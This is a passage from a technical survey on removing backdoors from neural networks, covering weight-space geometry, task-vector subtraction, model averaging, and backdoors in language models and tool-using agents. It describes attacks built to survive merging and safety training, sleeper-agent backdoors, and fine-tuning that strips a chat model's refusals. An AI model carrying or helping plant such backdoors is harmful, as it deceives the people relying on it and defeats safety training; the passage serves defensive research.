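Moving the weights far from the backdoored solution doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is removed. Reordering a network's neurons or rescaling its last layer can move the weights a long way while the trigger keeps working. Large movements aren't always necessary either, since Zhang and colleagues found working backdoors only about two units from a clean network.

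A rough calculation shows that moving the weights in a random direction would be an inefficient way to remove a backdoor. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. If the backdoor depended on only 100 directions in that space, a random step would put, on average, 100/11,000,000 of its squared length into those directions, or about 0.0009%. Nearly all of the movement would leave the backdoor unaffected, and much of it could harm the ordinary task. Real backdoors may well depend on more directions, but a successful repair almost certainly depends more on the direction in which the weights move than on the distance.

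This may be why it helps to measure the distance only over the weights in the final layers. For ten classes, the last layer of a ResNet-18 has only 5,120 weights, excluding biases, and 512 of them feed the attacker's class. Moving the weights in this layer is much more likely than moving those in earlier layers to affect whether a triggered image gets the attacker's label.

Even moving the weights away from the backdoored solution can fail. In tests by Iwahana and colleagues, feature shift tuning left an average attack success rate of 39.93% on CIFAR-10, and the BadNets trigger still worked on every image. Clean accuracy was almost unchanged. The settings may have been too gentle for those networks.

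By contrast, Iwahana and colleagues' own method doesn't try to move the weights far from the backdoored solution. For each class, it calculates the smallest shift in the last hidden layer that would make the network assign every clean image to that class. The attacker's class tends to need an unusually small shift, so the method can identify it. The method then fine-tunes the network to keep the correct labels even when that shift is applied. Average attack success fell to 2.43% on CIFAR-10 and to 2.39% on the road signs, where sharpness-aware fine-tuning had left it at 34.09%.

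So the distance the weights move probably accompanies backdoor removal more than it causes it. Any successful repair has to change the weights, and lasting repairs tend to change them in directions that affect how the network responds to the trigger. One could test this by moving copies of a backdoored network the same distance in several directions, keeping their clean loss equal, and comparing attack success. If distance were the cause, attack success would differ little between directions.

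### Backdoors in flat regions

All of these methods were designed for ordinary backdoors. *Flatness aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) found that advanced fine-tuning defences can easily push an ordinary backdoored network out of its backdoored region, but that an attacker can train the network into a flatter backdoored region that fine-tuning doesn't move it out of.

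Peng and colleagues included two attacks of this general kind, SBL and SAPA, in their comparison of repair methods on CIFAR-10. The table sets them beside ordinary BadNets. Trigger reconstruction here means Neural Cleanse, which searches for a pattern that could be the trigger and retrains the network to ignore it:

| Backdoor | Before | Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | Trigger reconstruction | Shared adversarial unlearning |
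|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 5% poisoned | 88.74% | 3.50% | 1.01% | 1.74% |
| SBL-BadNet, 5% | 93.48% | 60.03% | 0.59% | 0.60% |
| SAPA, 1% | 99.97% | 79.80% | 2.14% | 1.96% |

Sharpness-aware fine-tuning removes the ordinary backdoor but leaves the other two mostly in place. This would be expected if the method relies on curvature in the clean loss. Where that loss is flat, the gradient a short step away is no larger than the gradient at the current weights, so the method has little advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. The three attacks also differ in other ways, so flatness may not fully explain the results.

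The two methods on the right still work because they train the network on inputs that imitate the trigger's effect. This creates a slope that doesn't depend on the clean loss, so an attacker who flattens the clean loss doesn't necessarily flatten the repair loss.

These defenses also have limits. On ImageNet100, against an SBL backdoor whose trigger covers the whole image, Neural Cleanse left attack success unchanged at 97.56%. With 1% poisoning, attack success was still 39.29% after shared adversarial unlearning. Triggers that cover a whole image are probably harder to reconstruct than small patches.

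The sharp minima that Karim and colleagues measured are therefore not a feature of all backdoors. An attacker can partly control the shape of the basin, so a defender can't count on finding a sharp one.

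## The backdoor as a removable direction in weight space

If direction matters more than distance, a defender could look for the direction in weight space that produces the backdoor and move the weights back along it. Unlike the separate-basin hypothesis, this approach assumes that clean and backdoored networks share a region of low clean loss, and that the backdoor is a displacement within it, like the trigger weight $v$ in the linear classifier. Under that assumption, the repair doesn't have to cross a loss barrier.

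### Task vectors and weight disentanglement

Suppose fine-tuning on task $k$ takes a pre-trained network from weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ to $\theta_k$. The difference between the two is the task vector:

$$\tau_k = \theta_k - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

In 2022, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues showed that adding a task vector to a network's weights improves the network's performance on the task, and subtracting the vector worsens it. They called this task arithmetic. A coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much of the vector to add or subtract.

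Task arithmetic works only if the vectors don't interfere with each other. Guillermo Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues formalised this condition as weight disentanglement. For a backdoor, the two tasks are classifying clean images, with vector $\tau_c$, and giving triggered images the attacker's label, with vector $\tau_t$. The condition is then

$$f(x;\, \theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha_c\tau_c + \alpha_t\tau_t) = \begin{cases} f(x;\, \theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha_c\tau_c) & \text{if } x \text{ is clean} \\ f(x;\, \theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \text{ has the trigger,} \end{cases}$$

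where $f(x;\theta)$ is the network's output on input $x$. Each vector should affect only its own kind of input.

Real networks satisfy this only approximately. The disentanglement error measures how often the network with both vectors disagrees with the network that has only the relevant one:

$$\xi(\alpha_c, \alpha_t) = \sum_{i \in \{c,t\}} \Pr_{x \sim \mu_i}\big[f(x;\, \theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha_i\tau_i) \ne f(x;\, \theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha_c\tau_c + \alpha_t\tau_t)\big]$$

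Here $f$ is the predicted label, $\mu_c$ is the distribution of clean images, and $\mu_t$ is the distribution of triggered images. The error ranges from 0 to 2.

In the linear classifier, let the pre-trained weights be zero, let $\tau_c$ supply $w$, and let $\tau_t$ raise $v$ to 5. The trigger vector has no effect on clean images. A triggered frog scores 5 with the trigger vector alone and 3 with both vectors, so it gets the label "aeroplane" either way and adds nothing to the error. But a picture that scores −6 without the trigger would score −1 with the trigger and both vectors, so its label would differ from the one it gets with the trigger vector alone, which would add to the error.

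### Subtracting the trigger vector

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, apply this to CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions. Their method needs examples with the real trigger:

1. Collect a small set of triggered images with the attacker's label.
2. Fine-tune the suspect network $\theta_b$ on them, which gives new weights $\theta_{b+t}$.
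3. Take the change in weights, $\hat\tau_t = \theta_{b+t} - \theta_b$, as an estimate of the trigger vector.
4. Subtract a scaled copy from the suspect network, $\hat\theta_c = \theta_b - \alpha\hat\tau_t$, and choose $\alpha$ by trying a range of values on validation data.

Training the backdoor in further shows which way to move the weights to remove it, which distance alone can't do. Fine-tuning on triggered frogs labelled "aeroplane" raises $v$, say from 5 to 5.5, and subtracting ten times that change from the original 5 brings it to 0. It also shifts $w$ a little, because triggered frogs still have the features of frogs, so the subtraction slightly lowers clean accuracy.

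In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned 3% of the training images and the defender had 2,000 triggered ones. Only CLIP's image encoder (a model called ViT-B/32) was open to training. SUN397 is a collection of scenes, and the Blended trigger here is faint random noise, not a picture:

| Dataset and attack | Attack success before | After subtraction | Clean accuracy before | After subtraction |
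|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, BadNet | 99.96% | 0.02% | 88.77% | 85.61% |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet | 99.72% | 0.04% | 88.66% | 87.61% |
| SUN397, BadNet | 91.40% | 1.25% | 74.43% | 70.68% |
| ImageNet, BadNet | 93.56% | 1.96% | 67.23% | 63.85% |
| ImageNet, Blended | 99.91% | 0.00% | 67.50% | 66.06% |

The repair nearly erased the backdoor and lowered accuracy on clean images by one to four points. Sets of only triggered images worked better than sets that also included clean ones, and using larger sets did not clearly help.

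Abdelraheem and colleagues also measured the disentanglement error and found it low over a wide range of coefficients. The low error on clean images is nearly automatic, because they defined the clean vector as whatever remains of $\theta_b - \theta_{\text{pre}}$ after subtracting the scaled trigger vector. The pre-trained weights plus the clean vector are therefore the repaired network, so at full strength, low error on clean images shows only that the repair left most clean predictions unchanged. The error on triggered images is more informative, because it can be low only if adding the trigger vector to the original CLIP, with no other fine-tuning, makes CLIP respond to the trigger much as the backdoored network does.

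The trigger vector also transfers between datasets. A vector estimated on a backdoored ImageNet network cut BadNet's success rate on a CIFAR-100 network from 99.93% to 0.02%. It also worked on SUN397, where the trigger was the same but the attacker's label was different, cutting the success rate from 91.20% to 0.99%. The Blended vector harmed clean accuracy more on SUN397, lowering it from 74.81% to 62.91%, and left attack success at 5.08%. All these networks started from the same CLIP weights, which probably helped the vectors transfer.

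A defender with triggered images can also use gradient ascent, which raises the loss on those images until the network stops giving the attacker's label. Abdelraheem and colleagues found that one or two passes could match subtraction, but further passes often ruined clean accuracy. The linear classifier suggests a reason. On the triggered frog, the push on $v$ is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of "aeroplane". Because $1-p$ rises from 0.05 at $v = 5$ to 0.88 at $v = 0$, plain gradient ascent speeds up as the backdoor disappears and doesn't stop on its own. Subtraction moves along one fixed line, so the defender only has to choose how far to go.

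A more demanding comparison would be with true-trigger repair, since a defender who has the triggered images could often label them correctly and fine-tune on them. Abdelraheem and colleagues don't report that comparison or a retuning test, so a few poisoned examples might restore the backdoor even if the attack success rate is low after subtraction.

### Subtraction without the real trigger

The defender usually doesn't have the trigger. In that case, Abdelraheem and colleagues use DECREE, which searches for a small pattern that makes the encoder give similar features to any image carrying it. They add the pattern to clean images, see which label the suspect network gives, and compute the trigger vector from these images in place of images with the real trigger.

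They tested this on whole CLIP models that had been through further training on 500,000 captioned pictures, 1,500 of them poisoned. The table shows attack success on the larger of two models, ViT-L/14. CleanCLIP is an existing defence that fine-tunes on 100,000 clean pairs:

| Repair | BadNet | Blended | WaNet | BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.93% | 99.94% | 99.80% | 99.97% |
| CleanCLIP | 1.38% | 0.27% | 0.07% | 73.63% |
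| Gradient ascent, real trigger | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Subtraction, real trigger | 0.14% | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| Gradient ascent, reconstructed trigger | 49.32% | 99.93% | 0.00% | not possible |
| Subtraction, reconstructed trigger | 15.28% | 1.20% | 0.00% | not possible |

Clean accuracy started at about 75%. CleanCLIP reduced it to 69–71%, and subtraction reduced it to 72.7–74.4%. On the smaller model, fine-tuning on clean pairs also lowered accuracy on tasks that the new data didn't cover. After the BadNet attack, CleanCLIP reduced CIFAR-100 accuracy from 63.84% to 48.38%, whereas subtraction with the real trigger left it at 63.89%.

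With the real trigger, gradient ascent and subtraction work about equally well. With a reconstructed trigger, subtraction works much better than gradient ascent, but the BadNet backdoor still worked on 15.28% of triggered images. The defender could not have seen this directly, because the search for $\alpha$ tests the reconstructed trigger, not the real one. The search continues for about ten steps after the reconstructed trigger stops working, and ends early if clean accuracy drops too far. Clean accuracy had fallen by only 0.6 points here, so a larger $\alpha$ might have removed more of the backdoor.

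BadCLIP uses a patch that its designers optimised against CLIP, and DECREE couldn't reconstruct it. The result with the real trigger shows that the backdoor did have a usable direction, but the defender had no way to find it.

Even a good reconstruction can suggest the wrong target label. For SIG, the wave-pattern attack, the reconstructed pattern made both the backdoored model and a clean CLIP answer "television", but the attacker's label was "banana". Abdelraheem and colleagues found the real label by comparing the scores that the clean and backdoored models gave each class and picking the class whose score had shifted most. This requires a trusted copy of the original model, which defenders often have for public models such as CLIP.

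### A straight line from a clean network to a backdoored one

The subtraction experiments end at repaired networks, so one could still object that truly clean networks lie elsewhere. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, come closer to the original question. They fine-tuned CLIP on the same task with and without poisoning and called the difference between the results the backdoor vector:

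$$\text{BV} = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}$$

Clean accuracy stayed level while attack success rose sharply along the line $\theta_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,\text{BV}$, which runs from the clean network at $\lambda = 0$ to the backdoored one at $\lambda = 1$.

This is almost the experiment missing from the earlier measurements, because the network at the clean end never had a backdoor. For these networks, the result contradicts the straight-line reading and supports the no-barrier reading, with the usual caveat that Pawlak and colleagues plot accuracy rather than loss. It also fits the finding in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* that a working backdoor can lie very close to the clean weights.

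### Averaging the backdoor away

If clean and backdoored networks sit in one region of low clean loss, a defender can average their weights and expect the result to work. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, propose this as a repair for language models. They take the suspect weights $W_p$ and those of $n-1$ other models for the same task, often downloaded ones, and use the plain mean:

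$$W' = \frac{1}{n}\Big(W_p + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} W_k\Big)$$

This takes no training, and the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. The other models don't have to be clean, as long as they don't share the suspect model's backdoor.

In the main experiments, the models were copies of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews are positive, with 20% of the training data poisoned. The five attacks used different triggers:

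| Trigger | Backdoored model | Averaged with one clean model | Averaged with the clean model and the four other backdoored ones | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| An added sentence | 100.0% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| A sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Learned synonym swaps | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Words tied to the attacker's label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

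The clean model's figures are high because this task has only two labels, so an ordinary mistake on an altered sentence counts as a success for the attacker. Against that baseline, averaging the six models removes most of the backdoors. Averaging only the five backdoored models works nearly as well, and attacks using rare words then succeed 17.3% of the time. This case is the most useful in practice, because a defender who already had a clean model could use it directly.

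The linear classifier shows why averaging with one clean model often isn't enough. Averaging the backdoored classifier with $n-1$ clean ones reduces $v$ from 5 to $5/n$, so the triggered frog scores $-2 + 5/n$. With one clean classifier the score is 0.5, and the frog is still labelled "aeroplane". With two it is −0.33, and the label is correct. If the attacker trains longer and raises $v$ to 8, the defender needs four clean classifiers. Arora and colleagues found a similar effect. When they averaged a backdoored model trained for nine passes with a clean one trained for three, attack success was still 67.3%.

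Averaging a backdoored model with a clean one trained on other data can also do little to remove the backdoor. With a clean model trained on a different set of film reviews, the rare-word trigger still worked 99.5% of the time. Averaging in two more clean models, trained on business and product reviews, reduced this to 13.1%.

The repair also worked on larger models. On the film-review task, the rare-word trigger's success rate fell to 7.0% in Llama 2 and 5.0% in Mistral, each with seven billion parameters. Arora and colleagues also averaged a clean model with one whose backdoor made it produce a fixed malicious text. The text appeared in 98.5% of triggered replies before averaging and 2.0% after. The averaged model recovered only partly on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, scoring 55.5%, compared with 50.0% for the backdoored model and 61.8% for the clean one.

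All of this requires linear connectivity, since the average of two networks is the midpoint of the line between them, where a loss barrier tends to peak. With three or more networks, even flat loss along the line between each pair isn't quite enough, because the average of all the networks lies on none of those lines.

The BERT averages therefore also test whether backdoored and clean models sit in separate loss basins. The midpoints between the clean model and each of the five backdoored ones had 92.7% to 93.1% clean accuracy, compared with 91.9% to 92.8% for the backdoored models. A barrier would be most likely to show at the midpoint, and there was no sign of one. A shared starting point doesn't prevent barriers on every task, since Juneja and colleagues found them between copies of BERT fine-tuned with different random seeds.

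### Mixing with the pre-trained weights

A defender who can't find other fine-tuned models can usually download the original pre-trained one. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, combine it with the suspect model by choosing at random, for each weight, which model to copy:

$$w_{\text{mix}} = (1-m) \odot w_{\text{pre}} + m \odot w_{\text{backdoored}}$$

Each entry of $m$ is 0 or 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The defender then fine-tunes the mixture on a few clean examples. The method also resets the 200 word embeddings (the numbers that represent each word) that have changed suspiciously much given how common the word is. Fine-tuning can't correct the trigger word's embedding because clean examples rarely contain that word.

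With only 64 clean sentences, attack success on the film-review task fell from 100% to an average of 16.6% across seven attacks, and clean accuracy fell from 91.7% to 89.5%. After ordinary fine-tuning, all seven attacks still succeeded 100% of the time.

Mixing alone badly hurt clean accuracy. This isn't evidence of a barrier between clean and backdoored solutions, because the pre-trained model hasn't learned the task.

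Harder backdoors fit the idea of a shared region less well. On a task that asks whether two questions are duplicates, a trigger sentence still worked 88.7% of the time after repair with 64 clean examples. Zhang and colleagues plotted clean accuracy and attack success on a plane through weight space. For an easy backdoor, the plane had an area between the pre-trained and backdoored weights with high clean accuracy and low attack success. For the trigger sentence, attack success stayed above 70% whatever share of the backdoored weights they kept, and they suggest that the clean and backdoored models lie in different areas of high accuracy. But a plane covers only a tiny part of weight space, and the repair may have failed for lack of data, since attack success fell to 37.8% with 512 clean examples.

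### Backdoors that survive averaging

Averaging dilutes a backdoor only if the models don't all share it. If every model has $v = 5$, so does their average. This could happen without coordination, for example if several people trained their models on the same poisoned public dataset. Arora and colleagues assume the backdoors differ, and they don't test this case.

An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive merging. Pawlak and colleagues averaged one backdoored CLIP model with nine clean ones on two image tasks. After averaging, an ordinary BadNets backdoor had attack success rates of only 0.2% and 0.3%. A backdoor whose trigger exploited weaknesses already present in the original CLIP still had rates of 27.3% and 84.0%, and a strengthened version had 97.2% and 99.99%. Clean models fine-tuned from CLIP inherit those weaknesses, so averaging in more clean models doesn't dilute the trigger's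 effect in the same way.

Pawlak and colleagues tried to counter this by subtracting a generic backdoor vector, made with a plain white square as the trigger. They hoped that different backdoors had enough in common for one vector to weaken them all. It helped only modestly. Attack success fell from 84.0% to 66.8% in one case, but only from 99.99% to 99.83% against the strengthened version.

Knowing the real trigger makes a big difference here too. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested their method on merged models that carried a merge-resistant backdoor. It cut the backdoor's success rate to 0.14% or less and lowered clean accuracy by about half a percentage point. So a backdoor can survive averaging and still have a direction in weight space that a defender can subtract.

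Merging is also risky if the defender gets the other models from third parties. *BADTV* (2025) found that third-party task vectors can themselves contain backdoors.

### When the backdoor and the clean task overlap

Subtraction leaves the clean task unaffected only if the backdoor uses different directions in weight space from the clean task. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, tested this for a range of attacks on ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. They computed the angle between the average gradient over a batch of clean images and that over a batch of triggered ones. They count angles of about 70° or more as orthogonal, which is a loose standard, since the cosine of 70° is 0.34 and that of a right angle is 0.

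They also offer a theorem about why backdoors persist. Suppose the network first learns the backdoor, reaching weights $\theta_b$, and then learns the clean task, reaching $\theta_c$. If its output changes roughly linearly with the weights, then on a triggered image $x$

$$f(x;\theta_c) \approx f(x;\theta_b) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_b)^{\top}(\theta_c - \theta_b).$$

If clean training moves the weights at right angles to the gradient, the last term is zero and the response to the trigger doesn't change, even without a loss barrier. The same thing happens in the linear classifier, where training on clean images never moves $v$.

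In one experiment, they trained a network on poisoned data for 10 passes and then on clean data alone for 100. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, so the network clearly reached a better solution to the clean task, but the trigger still worked essentially every time. It is hard to explain the backdoor's survival by saying that the network couldn't leave its starting basin.

The same property should make a backdoor easier to remove on purpose, because a repair can change the weights behind it without disturbing the rest. The results only partly agree. The table shows attack success after four repairs. SEAM is a method that makes the network forget and then relearn its task:

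| Attack | Angle | Fine-pruning | Neural attention distillation | Adversarial neuron pruning | SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 79° | 1.5% | 0.9% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| SIG | 72° | 79.1% | 96.5% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| WaNet | 65° | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Instagram filter | 62° | 0.6% | 2.1% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Reflection | 61° | 99.9% | 99.0% | 94.3% | 27.0% |
| Composite | 43° | 91.3% | 93.9% | 94.9% | 52.4% |

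The Composite attack, whose trigger is a combination of ordinary image features, has a small angle, which coincides with strong resistance to repair. But Reflection and the Instagram filter have almost the same angle and opposite repair outcomes, and SIG resists two of the repairs despite a large angle. The angle is probably one of several factors that affect resistance to repair.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also measured the linearity of the neurons most involved in the backdoor. They made small changes to each layer's inputs and checked how well a straight-line fit predicted the changes in its outputs. The score was 0.99 for BadNets and 0.68 for Composite. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes them as arguing that a nearly perfect backdoor acts as an affine map (a linear function plus a constant), and notes that the argument gives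 no bounds on attack success. This linearity is in the network's inputs, and it doesn't imply that the network responds predictably to changes in its weights, which task arithmetic requires.

The general pattern still has support from *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), which cites the finding that existing defences struggle most when orthogonality or linearity is low. Abdelraheem and colleagues didn't test subtraction on Reflection or Composite, the two attacks in the table that all four repairs failed to remove. In the linear classifier, a trigger made of ordinary features would work through $w$ rather than a separate $v$, so subtracting its vector would directly reduce accuracy on the clean task.

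### Networks without shared pre-training

The networks that subtraction and averaging repaired all began as large pre-trained models. Abdelraheem and colleagues found that subtraction also worked on other kinds of pre-trained model, a convolutional version of CLIP and a transformer pre-trained without captions, though clean accuracy fell by as much as 9.5 points on the convolutional one.

Pre-training may well create the shared region. Fine-tuned copies all start at the same point, with the same neuron order, and usually move only a short way. Pawlak and colleagues say that adding and subtracting vectors relies on linear connectivity, which they attribute to the size of the model and the amount of pre-training. Size also seems to matter in the CLIP results, where the larger model generally kept more of its accuracy. Pawelczyk and colleagues found in 2024 that gradient ascent and similar methods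 failed to remove backdoors from smaller models, although gradient ascent worked well on CLIP.

To average networks trained from scratch, a defender would first have to align their neurons, which are in different orders, and perhaps also rescale them as Jordan and colleagues did. Subtraction avoids this alignment step because it uses only the suspect network and a further-trained copy of it, which keep the same neuron order. It works only if clean loss stays low along a single line from the backdoored weights, which is possible even if high barriers separate that network from every independently trained one. A researcher could test whether subtraction works on networks trained from scratch by applying the method of Abdelraheem and colleagues to a ResNet-18 trained from random weights on poisoned CIFAR-10.

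## Backdoors in language models

Most of the networks described so far are image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. A large language model can have billions of weights and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A backdoor might make it insult the user, refuse every request or add a line to a program. Researchers have found basins around language models too, but they mostly use the word for something other than a region of low clean loss.

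### Safety basins

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved four chat models with seven or eight billion weights step by step away from their trained weights in random directions. They scaled the change in each layer to the size of that layer's weights. At each step they counted how many of 80 harmful requests the model complied with. They call this the attack success rate, although the requests contain no backdoor trigger. The models kept refusing up to a certain distance and then abruptly stopped, while their scores on knowledge tests declined gradually. They call the region where refusals hold the "safety basin".

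*AsFT* (2025) formally defines the safety basin as the set of points, within fixed limits along two random directions, where the compliance rate stays below a threshold. The definition doesn't require a loss barrier at the edge or a second basin beyond it.

Deliberate fine-tuning can easily move a model out of this basin. After Peng, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on ten harmful examples, the share of 520 harmful requests it complied with rose from 0.2% to 85.2%.

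Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to all the weights of three models of similar size. They found flat-bottomed basins for general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety, and the basins were wider in larger models. But a small change to the weights in the worst direction destroyed every ability they tested.

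The steep sides partly reflect how these papers score the models. In the linear classifier, the triggered frog's label flips suddenly at $v = 2$, although the loss changes smoothly. Chen and colleagues similarly find a smooth landscape when they score probabilities instead of finished answers. They argue that thresholds aren't the whole explanation, because the wording of answers often changes inside the basin while the final answer stays correct. Still, a sudden drop in a yes-or-no score is not a loss barrier. The main experiments in both papers also use models without backdoors.

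Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how well a model performs after its weights change from $w$ to $w'$. Let $\bar S(w)$ be the average score when random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to each weight, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative normal distribution. Then

$$\bar S(w') \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar S(w)\big) - \frac{\|w'-w\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

For the safety of a seven-billion-weight model, they use $\bar S(w) = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.003$. The guaranteed score falls to 0.5 once the weights have moved by only 0.0038, while the noise has a length of about 250, some 65,000 times more. The same calculation would apply if the score were a backdoor's attack success rate, so a backdoor could survive a lot of random noise and still disappear after a tiny step in the right direction.

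### Survival after further training

The best-known evidence that backdoors persist in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They tried to remove backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers; reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour; and adversarial training, which uses inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour. Some triggered behaviours persisted through all three, according to the summary by Huang, Puri and colleagues in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026). Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

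This could equally mean that a loss barrier kept the models near their backdoored weights or that the safety training loss had no gradient with respect to the weights behind the backdoor, as with the trigger weight $v$. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues argued that a backdoor in an image classifier persists if training moves the weights at right angles to the backdoor loss gradient, and weakens only if the gradients of the new training loss and the backdoor loss conflict. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) cites earlier work that reached a similar conclusion by treating backdoor removal as multitask learning. If the two gradients are aligned, ordinary training strengthens the backdoor. Huang and colleagues describe a 2026 attack by Jing Cui and colleagues that aligns the gradients so that the backdoor survives repeated fine-tuning.

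Later tests of continued fine-tuning gave mixed results. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, planted backdoors in two models with four billion weights, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. They then fine-tuned each for five passes on 100 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions with good answers. In a second version, they added the real trigger to every prompt and kept the good answers, which is true-trigger repair. The table gives the range of attack success rates across both models and two kinds of trigger:

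| Behaviour when triggered | Before | After clean fine-tuning | After true-trigger repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults the user | 100% | 0–22.5% | 0–1% |
| Refuses the request | 97.5–100% | 92–100% | 0.5% |
| Adds a secret key to code | 98.5–99% | 95–99% | 84–91.5% |

The code backdoor is the most informative because it largely survived even training with the real trigger. The attackers had trained the model so that the backdoor activated only when the trigger appeared in a coding request, and other triggered requests got normal answers. The repair used general instructions, so the backdoored model already answered most of the repair prompts well, and training on them produced little gradient away from the backdoor. This result is what one would expect if the training data never activated the backdoor, and it is hard to explain by a barrier alone.

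Clean fine-tuning may have removed the insults but not the refusals for a similar reason. Kim, Lampos and Drayson had already trained the refusing models on 500 Alpaca examples while planting the backdoor, so more training of the same kind probably changed them less. With one of the triggers, clean fine-tuning changed the insulting Gemma model's next-token probabilities on clean prompts almost twice as much as the refusing Gemma model's.

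Backdoors also persist in much smaller models. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) reports that one pass of fine-tuning on clean data left attack success at an average of 99% across 17 backdoored models.

### Overwriting an unknown backdoor with a known one

If training on clean data doesn't affect the backdoor, a defender might choose data that does. Huang and colleagues tested a way to do this without knowing the original trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the original backdoor.

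The experiments used Qwen3-8B as an agent that can call tools to manage files, email and bank accounts. The triggers included locations, internet addresses, languages and a formal writing style. For example, an agent might delete a directory whenever its instructions place the user in Reykjavik. Before the repair, the backdoor behavior occurred nearly 100% of the time with the trigger and almost never without it.

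Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor had four outcomes:

| What happened to the original backdoor | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | about 56% |
| Rerouted: the old trigger now sets off the defender's action | 19% |
| Partly preserved | 10% |
| Persisted | 15% |

Training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed most of the surviving backdoors. In 35 of 40 runs, the original action succeeded less than 5% of the time afterwards.

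An attacker can make the first step less effective by planting several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four, adding the defender's backdoor erased only 28 of the attacker's 78 backdoors, about 36%. The second step still worked fairly well, since 19 of 21 original backdoors had success rates below 5% after the defender trained the model to ignore the added trigger.

These results suggest that backdoors interfere with one another through mechanisms they share. When the old and new triggers were of the same type, such as two locations, the original backdoor never persisted. However, the researchers had trained the model to output a set phrase whenever a trigger appeared, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. A real defender wouldn't know the attacker's phrase, if there was one, so this pattern may not hold in practice.

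The 56% figure shows that substantial further training can remove a backdoor, so any barrier around these backdoors could often be crossed. It would help to know how many backdoors the same amount of training on benign examples alone would remove. All the experiments also used one model and one set of agent tasks.

The repair may leave part of the backdoor behind. Huang and colleagues examined a repaired model that behaved normally, but tokens related to the original trigger still appeared in its middle layers. A retuning test would show whether such traces make the backdoor quick to restore.

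### Removing one direction from the activations

A defender who knows the trigger can be much more precise. NEEDLE, the method of Kim, Lampos and Drayson, edits the weights directly without further training. It works on the model's activations, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to for every token:

1. Run 100 prompts with and without the trigger and average each layer's activations over the response. The difference between the two averages, after a small adjustment and scaling to length 1, is the backdoor direction $b$.
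2. Compare refused harmful requests with answered ones to find four directions involved in refusal. These form the columns of a matrix $R$.
3. Take the part of the backdoor direction that lies outside the refusal directions, $u = b - RR^{\top}b$.
4. In layers 12 to 34, change each matrix $W$ that writes to the activations to

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\|u\|^2}.$$

5. After each layer, make a further correction for any remaining drift in the refusal directions.

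The edited matrices can no longer write anything along $b$. For example, suppose the activations have two coordinates and the first is the refusal direction. If $b = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $u = (0, 0.8)$. A column of weights $(1, 2)$ writes $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.2$ along $b$. The edit changes the column to $(1, -0.75)$, which writes $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$ along $b$ and leaves the refusal coordinate at 1.

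Across six backdoors per model, average attack success fell from 99.5% to 1.67% on Gemma and from 99.08% to 5.00% on Qwen. Scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1% in relative terms. The method also cut attack success from 100% to 0.5% on a Gemma model with 12 billion weights.

Protecting refusal matters because the backdoor and refusal directions overlap. When Kim, Lampos and Drayson removed the backdoor direction without this protection, the share of harmful requests that one Gemma model answered rose by 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 with the full method. The overlap is largest for backdoors that make the model refuse. These backdoors were the hardest to remove and still worked up to 15.5% of the time on Qwen.

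NEEDLE supports the idea that a backdoor is a removable direction. A small edit can disable these backdoors while barely changing the model's behaviour on clean prompts. This doesn't prove that clean loss stays low all the way from the original model to the edited one, because NEEDLE tested only the finished edit.

For the code backdoor, the comparison between NEEDLE and true-trigger repair is not entirely fair. NEEDLE removed the backdoor completely, but it estimated its direction from coding prompts, while true-trigger repair fine-tuned the model on general instructions. Fine-tuning on triggered coding prompts with safe answers might have worked much better.

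### Reading the trigger from the weight change

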